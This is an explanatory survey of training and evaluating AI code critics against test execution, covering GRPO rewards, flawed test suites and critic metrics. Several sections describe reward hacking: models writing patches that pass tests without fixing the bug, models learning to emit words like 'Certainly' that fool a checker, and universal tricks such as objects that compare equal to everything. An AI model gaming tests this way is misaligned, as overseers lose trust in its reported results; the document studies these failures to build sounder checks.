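# Training AI code critics on test results and judging how far to trust them

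## What a code critic does and why tests can check it

A code critic is an AI model that reads a programming task and a program that another model wrote for it, predicts whether the program will pass its tests, and explains what is wrong with it. Software companies want such critics because language models now write more code than people can read carefully. AI safety researchers are also interested in them because code is an unusually good place to learn how far people can trust AI supervision of AI. Running a program shows whether the critic was right, at least for the behavior the tests cover, while there is no equivalent check when a model calls another model's essay unconvincing. A critic may be unnecessary where tests exist, and much of the research is about when its judgement adds something true to what the tests already show.

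### One faulty function

The generator is the model that writes the program (some papers call it the coder, actor or policy). The executor is a sandbox, an isolated environment that runs the program against its tests and returns pass or fail. The critic returns a verdict (its prediction of pass or fail, often as a probability) and a critique (a written account of the fault and how to repair it). Some critics produce only one of the two.

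The function below simplifies an example from OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024). The task is to open a file only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`.

```python
import os

def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError(path)
    return open(full)
```

Suppose the task comes with three tests, and the sandbox holds a file at each path.

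| Path in the test | Required result | What the function does |
|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/notes.txt` | opens the file | opens the file |
| `/etc/passwd` | refuses | refuses |
| `/safedir_old/notes.txt` | refuses | opens the file |

A program has to pass every test, so the executor returns fail. A critic that gave this program a 10% chance of passing would have the verdict right. A useful critique would point out that `startswith` compares characters and ignores directory boundaries, so the function also opens files in `/safedir_old`, which begins with the same eight characters as `/safedir`. It would suggest comparing the paths with `os.path.commonpath`, which works directory by directory.

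A different critique might wrongly warn that an attacker could use two dots to climb out of the directory, so that `/safedir/../etc/passwd` would open the system's password file. The warning is plausible because this is a common security hole, but here `abspath` shortens the path to `/etc/passwd` before the comparison, and the function rejects it. A generator that followed the critique would add a needless check and leave the real fault in place. Yet the critique's verdict, fail, would still match the executor's result.

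Anyone who doubts the warning about the two dots can check it by running the function on that path. But the tests don't cover every problem. The critique that OpenAI published for the original code also mentioned symbolic links, which are directory entries that point to a file somewhere else. `abspath` does not follow such links, so a link inside `/safedir` can still lead out of it, even after the switch to `commonpath`. None of the three tests contains a link, so after the repair the executor would return pass for a program that is still vulnerable. Researchers call the executor's result the execution ground truth when they use it as the standard for judging a critic, and its reliability depends on the tests.

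### Why people want AI critics

Company records show the shortage of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief had asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared body of code. By April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, while the pool of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that got automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but that measure misses faults nobody has noticed.

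In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding, while 22% found it easier. Subtly incorrect code had become more common for 40% and less common for 26%. Developers who used AI for review did not report less trouble keeping up. Newman and colleagues suspect that heavy workloads push people towards AI review, which would hide any relief it brings, so the survey cannot establish whether the tools help. Anthropic, which sells an AI reviewer, reports in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that the share of its own pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% before it introduced the tool to 54% afterwards. These figures do not show how many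 of the comments were correct.

Hiring more reviewers would not remove the problem, because people miss bugs even when they have time. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) found that paid reviewers caught fewer deliberately inserted bugs than model critics did, including OpenAI's purpose-trained CriticGPT, even though the reviewers typically spent around fifty minutes on an example. The models also reported bugs that did not exist. Scalable oversight is the field that tries to keep human judgement of AI output accurate as that output becomes too difficult for people to assess unaided, often by training other models to help them.

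There is reason to hope that a critic can keep pace with a generator of similar ability. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, point out that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong may take one well-chosen check. A single path is enough to show that `open_safe` is wrong, though no single input can show that a program is right.

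### How a generator learns from test results

We can also use test results to train the generator. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs and receives a numerical reward for each, and training makes the highly rewarded outputs more likely. For code, the reward can come directly from the executor, which returns 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise.

A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The generator writes several programs for the same task, which together form a rollout group, and GRPO compares each program with the rest of its group. The comparison yields a number called the advantage:

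A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

Here R is the program's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the rewards in its group. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If two programs in a group of eight pass, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing program gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. The advantages for other groups of eight are as follows.

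| Programs that pass | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the top and bottom rows every reward equals the mean, so the generator learns nothing from that task. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for pass/fail rewards the standard deviation is exactly the factor that scales the update, so the update is largest when half the group passes.

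Unanimous groups are common. If the generator solves a task with probability p on each attempt, a group of eight is unanimous with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is under 1% at p = 0.5 and about 85% at p = 0.02. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the 85% figure for a model at the worst point of its training. Bay and Yearick calculated from the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal. Some of those are problems the model always solves, where little is lost. The loss matters most on hard tasks, where the generator has the most to learn. Larger groups help, but the executor has to run every program in them. For a task with a 5% success rate, Bay and Yearick put the group size needed to recover 95% of the full signal at 69 programs.

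GRPO also gives every token in a program the same advantage. A token is the word fragment or symbol that a language model writes at each step. If `open_safe` were one of the six failures above, its correct call to `abspath` would receive −0.58, just like its faulty call to `startswith`. One result for the whole program is not enough to tell which part earned it, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

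Some of the misplaced credit cancels out. Because the advantages sum to zero, an opening line that all eight programs share gets no net push in the plain form of the update. Credit is still misplaced on details that differ between programs but don't affect the result. For example, a variable name that happens to appear in both passing programs is reinforced, and this error averages out only over many more groups. In an idealised calculation for a 100-token patch with 20 edited tokens, *BoostAPR* (2026) finds that assigning credit perfectly to the edits would cut the variance of the update fivefold.

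The problem can also be addressed without a critic. In *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026) run a failing program alongside a known correct one, find the earliest point where the two behave differently, and apply the advantage only there. Their generator solved 82.1% of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 3.1 percentage points more than with ordinary GRPO. However, the method needs a correct solution to every task.

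How much a critic could add depends on its output. A score between 0 and 1 can distinguish between eight failing programs that the executor marks alike, which gives training some signal from that group. But a single score per program doesn't show which part of the program is at fault. A critique that identifies the faulty line does provide that information, if it is correct and the training method can use it.

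### Scoring, explaining and supplying reward

People use code critics for three jobs. A critic can score programs to help decide which ones to run, merge or throw away. It can explain faults so that a person or the generator can repair them. It can also supply reward during training, so that its scores affect what the generator learns to write. A critic that does one of these jobs well may not do the others well.

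A critic can correctly explain what is wrong with a patch and still score it as acceptable, or reject a faulty patch for the wrong reason. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework, at three levels of effort. Of the patches, 55 were wrong although they had passed the original tests. The models wrote 495 reviews of those 55 patches and accepted the patch in 290 of them. In 111 of the 290, the reviewer named the defect that made the patch wrong but accepted it anyway. Of the 205 rejections, 146 named that defect and 36 named something else.

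The 111 can be read more charitably. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so a reviewer could notice the problem and still reasonably accept the patch. Reviewers who rejected a patch for some other reason may also have found a real fault that no test covers. Language models did this sorting, and no person validated it. Even so, a count of correct verdicts would have left out most of what these reviewers noticed.

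Cao and He (2026) report in *ExecuCritic* that a model merely prompted to act as a critic wrote fluent comments but often predicted that plausible wrong programs would pass. They also tested a scorer that returned only a number. The system's average success rate was 46.5% with this scorer and 48.3% with a critic that also wrote diagnoses. Cao and He attribute the difference to the missing diagnoses, which seems likely, but the number-only scorer was also somewhat worse at telling passing programs from failing ones, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the text.

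Supplying reward is harder still, because training the generator can multiply the critic's errors. Suppose a critic slightly overrates programs with long explanatory comments. On a fixed collection of programs, this might cause only a handful of mistakes. In training, the generator would be rewarded for long comments and would write more and more of them. For reasons like this, Trębacz and colleagues treat the training-time checker and the reviewer that developers see as separate designs. The checker should catch as many errors as possible, even if it raises false alarms, whereas developers will switch off a reviewer that raises too many. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a generator trained too hard against a single shared checker may produce overly cautious or stylised code.

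Execution can test all of this, though some parts less directly than others. To check a verdict, researchers need only compare it with the executor's result. They can then measure how well the critic ranks programs and whether its stated probabilities match the pass rates. To check a critique, someone has to run the input it names, or apply the suggested repair and rerun the tests. Many critiques are specific enough for this. Of the 232 rejections that Shen and colleagues collected, including rejections of correct patches, 216 gave a concrete input with its output or a command with its result. To test a critic that supplies reward, researchers have to train one generator with the critic and one without, then run both on problems that neither has seen.

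## Getting test results that deserve to be called ground truth

The critic is trained on thousands of programs, each labeled pass or fail by the executor that ran its tests. Training does not distinguish wrong labels from correct ones, so the critic learns to predict the executor's mistakes along with its correct results.

### How researchers make a label

First, a generator writes many programs for each task, preferably some that work and some that don't. *GenX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to write both code and tests, sampled 40 times for each introductory problem and 160 times for each competition-level one. The researchers put the programs into a standard format to discard any that differed only in layout. They then kept only the programs that passed, but a critic's training set needs the failures as well.

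The executor's sandbox is a container with only the files and libraries that the task needs. Isolation protects the machine and helps keep the label accurate. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how that research group runs the benchmark of the same name, which has 500 tasks from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The containers have no network access, and Epoch AI deletes the part of each project's history that came after the bug report, because it contains the human fix and a model could copy it. The executor also needs a time limit, because a program stuck in a loop would never return a result. If the limit is too short, correct but slow programs fail.

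For a small exercise, a test is an input with its expected output, but changes to an existing project need more. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each SWE-bench Verified task has two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other passes on the original code and should still pass after the change, which catches damage elsewhere in the project. The generator has to write a change that passes both sets without seeing them.

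Researchers benefit from keeping the executor's error trace as well as the pass or fail label. The trace shows which test failed and which line of code raised the error. It helps distinguish a program that gave a wrong answer from one that never started because a library was missing. Researchers can also compare the trace with a critique that claims to have found the fault.

### How labels go wrong

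The faulty `open_safe` function from the previous section would have passed without its third test. A wrong program that passes its tests is a false positive, and small test suites produce many of them. APPS, a widely used collection of programming problems, has about five tests per problem on average. Wang and colleagues started from a cut-down version with fewer than two tests per problem. They had a model propose new inputs and ran these on a known correct solution to get the right outputs, which raised the average to 184. Any mistake in that solution would become part of the tests.

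Tests can also produce false negatives by rejecting correct code. If a test for `open_safe` required the error message "access denied", which the task never mentions, most correct versions would fail. OpenAI gives a real case from the Python tool pylint, where the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description doesn't mention that name, so a model can fix the bug correctly and still fail because the import breaks before any test runs. In another case, from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers one bug but the tests check fixes for three.

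Unreliable environments can produce either error. If the sandbox lacked the file `/safedir/notes.txt`, every correct version of `open_safe` would fail. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines. A test may need network access, for example. Models had solved 11 of those 16 tasks in at least one run elsewhere.

### How common the errors are

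In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write patches that pass a task's tests without solving the problem. The first version of the audit reported such patches for 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (28.5%) and 4 of 16 tasks from R2E-Gym, a training set (25%). Rajan later lowered the SWE-bench Verified figure to 11 tasks (22.4%), because the only passing patch found for the other three was the gold patch, the fix that the project itself had adopted. The R2E-Gym figure is now given as two to four tasks, because Rajan had not stored the patches and could not recheck them.

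Even the corrected rate depends heavily on the attacker and on what counts as wrong. When shown 30 lines of the gold patch, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got wrong patches past the tests on 28 of the same 49 tasks (57%), compared with 32% without those lines. If we count only the original audit's patches that give wrong results on an input mentioned in the bug report, the rate is 8.2%.

An attack shows which wrong patches a test suite can accept, but these may be very different from the patches that generators submit. On the DeepSWE 1.1 benchmark, Rajan's attacker beat the tests on 9 of 112 tasks. Among 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, the audit confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%, though it used a strict standard and all the verdicts came from models. TestJack, another audit that Rajan cites, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs, but it used different models and a different rule, so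 the true rate of wrong patches among those that pass this benchmark is poorly known. In SWE-smith, a public training set, Rajan confirmed 324 wrong fixes among 5,016 runs, or about 6%.

When a critic judges ordinary attempts by a fixed generator, most of the errors it has to catch are the kind that generators normally submit. The attack rate matters more once a score is used to train the generator, because training favours anything that passes.

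False negatives may be the larger problem on repository tasks. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. OpenAI chose these tasks because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is more than the 5–10% error rate Epoch AI had earlier estimated.

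OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and urged other developers to stop too. Its other reason was memorisation, since every frontier model it tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. On one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes, so a pass on that task partly measures memory. A critic trained on such passes may learn to favour programs that contain the remembered name, even though the task description doesn't explain why that name is needed.

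Flawed tests are also common in training data. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used language models to judge tasks in SWE-Gym, a training set of repository tasks, and found that 55% of the tasks judged had a test that rejects correct fixes.

### The leaky suite experiment

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) directly tests how much false positives affect training. The study was preregistered, so Zhang fixed the main comparisons and thresholds before seeing the data. It used MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise.

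Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks. One set of runs rewarded programs for passing the original tests, and the other rewarded them for passing the extra tests instead. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds, the groups of eight programs and the 400 training steps. Zhang then used the extra tests to score all the trained models on 292 tasks they had not trained on, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+.

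The models trained on the extra tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided in advance that a gap under 1.5 points was tolerable. Both sets of models improved on their starting point, so failed training does not explain the small gap.

Yet many wrong programs had earned rewards under the weak suite. The models that trained on it collected 8.37 points more reward during training, with no matching gain on new tasks. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward on the original tests but failed the extra ones. Of these, 47.57% contained real bugs, with a wide uncertainty range of 36.4% to 60.5%. Most of the others failed for reasons that were not the model's fault: some extra tests rejected correct code, some used inputs that the task did not allow, and some programs ran into time or memory limits. The share with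 real bugs was 68.84% under the first classification rules and fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. This part of the analysis was exploratory.

A check that took little compute predicted, before training, where false positives would appear. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The tasks' ranking on this measure had a 0.80 correlation with their ranking by the share of rewards that later went to false positives. On the tasks the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Zhang repeated the whole experiment with two other small models.

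| Model | Correlation between the early check and later false positives | Extra share of false positives on flagged tasks | Rewarded false positives with real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.80 | 43.8 points | 48% |
| deepseek-coder-1.3b | 0.81 | 45.6 points | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.70 | 34.4 points | 63% |

The models do not seem to have learned to exploit the gaps. The share of false positives did not grow after the first training steps. The untrained models already made most of the same characteristic mistakes, and in the task that let through the most false positives, all 55 buggy programs were different. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected errors the models were already making.

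Exploitation might need more than 400 steps to develop, so Zhang did 12 new runs of 800 steps with the DeepSeek and Llama models, and again found no growth. The DeepSeek result is fairly firm, but for Llama the test would have missed a rise of about four points 63% of the time.

The experiment used small models on short exercises, and the longer runs used the same 250 tasks. With five seeds, it could not reliably detect a difference between 0.2 and 1.5 points. It provides little evidence about large agents that work for hours in a repository.

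Zhang also trained generators, and the same errors probably harm a critic more. A generator that earns a reward for one buggy program still learns from the other tasks. A critic has to reproduce the label itself, so one that predicted the original MBPP results perfectly would approve every buggy program that passed the tests, including many that a stronger model can recognise as buggy by reading them.

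### Why persistent errors differ from random ones

Suppose the executor returned the wrong result at random one time in ten. A correct program would get an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, so over many runs training would still favour correct programs. A critic's best predictions would be 90% and 10% instead of 100% and 0%, but it would still rank correct programs above wrong ones.

A gap in a test suite lets the same wrong program pass every time, so the errors do not average out in this way. Suppose a group has eight programs, of which two are correct, two are wrong but pass because of the gap, and four fail. GRPO gives all four passing programs an advantage of +1.00. If failing programs replaced the two correct ones, the two wrong programs that pass would get +1.73 each. Zhang found that in 12–14% of groups with at least one passing program, every pass was a false positive. More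 data makes the problem worse for a critic, because the critic gets better at predicting a label that is consistently wrong.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors of both kinds in an arithmetic checker and trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on the final result. Systematic false positives did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, as the models had started writing imitation Python code followed by an invented output.

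Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity that they call conditional advantage:

C(t) = average of A\* over the outputs that contain t

Here t is the pattern that fools the checker, and A\* is the advantage an output would get from a perfect checker. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, so A\* is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If t appears in one correct answer and three wrong ones, C(t) = (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5. Training on the faulty checker then makes the model produce t more often, even though t appears mostly in wrong answers. Among patterns that were common at the start, those with a negative C(t) led to collapse, and those with a positive C(t) led to a plateau.

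The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how well the trained models would do. One version accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low. Egashira and colleagues then made it accept near misses on one side only. This reduced its initial errors, but the models trained with it were worse. Using a perfect checker once every ten steps mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using one every two steps.

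Zhang's much milder result is compatible with this. The word "python" got past the arithmetic checker on every problem, so a model could learn to use it everywhere. The gaps in MBPP's tests differ from task to task, so a bug that one suite misses is of little use in another. A trick that works on any suite, such as returning an object that compares equal to everything, is closer to the arithmetic case, so audits should focus on tricks of that kind.

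The evidence on false negatives is less consistent. In the arithmetic experiments they only delayed training, even when the checker rejected every correct answer in English. One model switched to Chinese and kept improving. On SWE-Gym, however, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* found that models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two held-out benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks. The results may differ because a model can learn to avoid English but has no general way to guess that a hidden test requires a function called `get_annotation`. The SWE-Gym audit also dealt with false positives, though, so the gain can't be attributed to false negatives alone.

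Filtering the original SWE-Gym tasks by pass rate brought no such gain. Pass-rate filters usually keep tasks that the generator solves only some of the time, because it learns nothing from a task when its attempts all pass or all fail. A test that rejects some correct fixes also produces mixed results, so the filter keeps that task too.

### What passing leaves out

Maintainers may reject a change even if it passes accurate tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written changes. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, they would have rejected about half of those that had passed the tests, sometimes for poor style but often for basic functional errors that the tests had missed. The maintainers' judgments are imperfect too, since they approved only 68%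 of the human-written changes that their projects had already adopted. After METR adjusted for this, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test score. The five models in the study date from 2024 and 2025.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tries to grade whether a maintainer would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that maintainers wrote for their own projects, each with a list of requirements. Besides correct behaviour, these can cover the size of the change, the project's conventions and the quality of the tests the model wrote. For example, the model's tests have to fail on the original, broken code, because otherwise they would not detect the bug. Some requirements are blockers, and a change that misses one scores zero.

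One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints all of a program's warnings to standard error, the channel for error messages. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a longer warning, then wrote the remaining lines directly to standard error. The output is the same as the approved version's, so an ordinary output test can't detect the difference. But if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, only the first line will go to the new destination, a problem the maintainer made a blocker.

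Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and stricter requirements than version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and Cognition's own SWE-2 model fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. The scores combine correctness with quality, so they don't show how much of the shortfall ordinary tests would have caught. Language models grade some of the requirements, and Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop developers from training on them, which makes outside checks difficult. In *FrontierCode 1.1*, Epoch AI rates the earlier version "Not enough info".

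Test results alone cannot teach a critic to raise the objection to `LOG_WARNING()`, because both versions have the same label. Researchers who want a critic to learn that kind of judgement need labels from maintainers, even though those labels will sometimes disagree.

### Auditing a suite before training a critic

Rajan had one language model try to write better tests and another judge them, then ran the tests. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the gold patch, so they would have rejected the correct fix. In one run, the judging model marked 7 of 8 weak tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. Models are useful for proposing tests and attacks, but execution should decide whether they work wherever it can.

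The following procedure combines checks from these studies.

1. Run the reference solution several times in the container that will produce the labels. It should pass every time. For a change to an existing project, run the tests on the unrepaired code too, and make sure that those for the bug fail. The script that installs a patch should stop if any part does not fit. One of Rajan's scripts dropped such parts and ran the tests anyway, which gives a label to a program that nobody wrote.

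2. Sample programs from the generator that the critic will judge, and run those that pass against a larger set of tests. Sixteen samples will find the worst tasks but cannot clear the others. If one passing program in ten is wrong, 14 passing samples will all be correct 23% of the time (0.9¹⁴). It takes 29 to bring that below 5%.

3. Ask a strong model for programs that pass without solving the task. Compare each with the reference, in case it is simply the correct fix. Then find an input that the task description covers and on which the two behave differently.

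4. Write a correct solution that looks unlike the reference, as FrontierCode's authors do, and see whether it passes. Read the error traces as well. If many different programs fail because the same unmentioned name is missing, the test is probably too narrow.

5. Repair the worst tasks first. In Zhang's data, fixing 18 of the 250 suites would have removed about half of the false positives. Keep a new test only if the reference passes it and the wrong program fails it, and count a skipped test as a failed check.

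6. Run every program again on the repaired suite and replace the old labels. Where the result is still in doubt, leave the program out of the training set instead of recording a fail.

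## Measuring a critic against test results

Researchers can compare a critic's verdicts with the executor's results in several ways, and a critic can do very well on one measure and badly on another. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is the least informative measure. If 90% of programs pass, a critic that predicts that every program will pass is right 90% of the time without reading any of them.

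One invented example illustrates all the measures below. It has ten programs, five for an easy task A and five for a hard task B. Each program's score is the critic's probability that it will pass.

| Program | Critic's score | Executor's result |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | pass |
| A2 | 0.9 | pass |
| A3 | 0.8 | fail |
| A4 | 0.6 | pass |
| A5 | 0.6 | pass |
| B1 | 0.4 | fail |
| B2 | 0.4 | fail |
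| B3 | 0.2 | pass |
| B4 | 0.1 | fail |
| B5 | 0.1 | fail |

### Verdicts at a threshold

Suppose we set a threshold of 0.5, so that the critic classifies a program as passing if its score is at least 0.5. A positive is a program that the critic classifies as passing. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of programs passing the tests that are positives, here 4/5 = 0.8. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of programs failing the tests that are positives, here 1/5 = 0.2. In the previous section, a false positive was a wrong program that the tests accepted. Here we judge the critic against the test results, so a false positive is a program that fails the tests but that the critic classifies as passing.

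Youden's index combines the two rates:

J = TPR − FPR = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

A perfect critic has J = 1. A critic that accepts passing and failing programs equally often has J = 0, so a critic can no longer score well by accepting every program. But J depends on the threshold. At 0.85, the critic accepts only A1 and A2, so J = 0.4 − 0 = 0.4. At 0.15, it accepts all five passing programs and three failing ones, so J = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

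J counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it doesn't show which kind a critic makes more often. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) had two open models judge their own programs with a one-word answer and no reasoning. On BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that use software libraries, the published figures imply that Qwen3-Coder accepted about 82% of its passing programs and 65% of its failing ones (J = 0.17). For gpt-oss-20b, the rates were about 55% and 32% (J = 0.23). Qwen3-Coder would therefore let through most failing programs, while gpt-oss-20b would reject nearly half of the passing ones.

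Whether it is worse for a critic to reject a correct patch or accept a wrong one depends on what happens after the verdict. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) studied a language model that scores patches for SWE-bench Verified. With one patch per issue, submitting only patches that scored at least 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected almost a quarter of the correct patches and there was no second attempt. This measure gives no credit for stopping wrong patches, which might matter more to a maintainer.

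### Ranking and calibration

AUC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random passing program gets a higher score than a random failing one, with a tie counting as half. The table has five passing and five failing programs, which make 25 pairs. A1 and A2 each outscore all five failing programs, A4 and A5 each outscore four, and B3 outscores two. The AUC is therefore (5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 2)/25 = 0.80, where guessing would give 0.5.

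AUC uses only the order of the scores, so it cannot show whether programs with a score of 0.9 really pass 90% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures that. We sort the programs into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its pass rate:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of programs in the bin) × |average score − pass rate|

If the scores are split into two bins at 0.5, the upper five programs have an average score of 0.76 and a pass rate of 0.80. The lower five have an average score of 0.24 and a pass rate of 0.20. Both gaps are 0.04, so the ECE is 0.04. Researchers usually use ten bins. Here, each of those would hold at most two programs, and the ECE would rise to 0.36. Comparing ECE figures from different bins or from small samples is unwise.

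The Brier score needs no bins and is the average of (score − result)², where the result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Lower is better. A1 adds 0.01 to the sum, but A3, a failing program with a score of 0.8, adds 0.64. The average over all ten is 0.196.

A Brier score means little without the base rate, the share of programs that pass. Here the base rate is 0.5, so a critic that gave every program 0.5 would score 0.25. If 95% of programs passed, a critic that gave them all 0.95 would score about 0.05, which looks much better but takes no more skill. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) recommends a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the critic's Brier score to the score from always guessing the base rate. For our critic it is 1 − 0.196/0.25 = 0.22.

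Two other critics score the same ten programs. The ranking critic gives every passing program 0.9 and every failing program 0.8. The base-rate critic gives every program 0.5.

| Critic | J at 0.5 | AUC | ECE (two bins) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.196 |
| Ranking | 0 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.325 |
| Base-rate | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 |

The ranking critic is ideal for deciding which of several programs to run first. But if we applied a rule such as "merge anything above 0.75" to its scores, we would merge every failing program. We also can't use its scores to decide when to ask the generator for another attempt, since the best program in a bad batch still gets 0.8.

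The base-rate critic correctly predicts how many programs in a large batch will pass, which might help someone plan sandbox time. But it cannot choose between programs, and as a reward it would give every rollout in a group the same score, which provides no training signal for GRPO. Its perfect ECE is misleading, a known problem that *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) calls "bucket collapse".

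The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration, but it doesn't show which one is poor. It puts the ranking critic last, behind the base-rate critic, which never reads the code. Yet the ranking critic is much easier to repair. Anyone with some labelled programs could move its threshold to 0.85, where J is 1, or map its two scores to 1 and 0. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) reports the average of score minus result, which shows the direction of the error. For the ranking critic this average is +0.35, so it is overconfident. No adjustment can help the base-rate critic, because its scores contain no information about individual programs.

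This repair may stop working if the generator changes. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers, on wrong mathematics answers from a large and a small Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the large model's wrong answers more often than the small model's. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did, about as many as expected by chance.

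### Picking the best of N

Many studies have the generator write N programs for a task and report how often the critic's top choice passes the tests. This measure, called best-of-N accuracy, matches a common use of critics. The critic compares only programs for the same task, so it gets no credit for recognising which tasks are easy.

A critic's best-of-n result depends only on which program it ranks first. Suppose two programs in a group of eight pass. One critic ranks a passing program first and the other passing program last, so it succeeds at best-of-8 with an AUC of only 6/12 = 0.50. A second critic ranks a failing program first and the two passing programs next, so it fails at best-of-8 with an AUC of 10/12 = 0.83. The first critic would be a poor filter for the other seven programs, and a poor reward if training used all eight scores. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports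 a similar mismatch in two trained critics, which had nearly equal selection gains even though their AUCs differed by 0.095 and their ECEs differed threefold.

Larger groups make best-of-N success depend on even less of the critic's scoring. Iyengar proved that as N grows, best-of-N success approaches the pass rate among programs in the critic's highest score range. With enough samples, some program will land in that range, so the critic's accuracy on lower-scoring programs stops affecting the result. In our table, the highest range holds A1 and A2, which both pass, so the original critic would look perfect.

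Best-of-N accuracy also depends on the generator, because no critic can pick a passing program from a group that has none. A useful report therefore includes the success rate of a random pick and the share of groups with at least one passing program. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) also calculates ECE and Brier scores for the selected answers alone. This is sensible because picking the highest-scoring answer tends to select answers the critic overrates.

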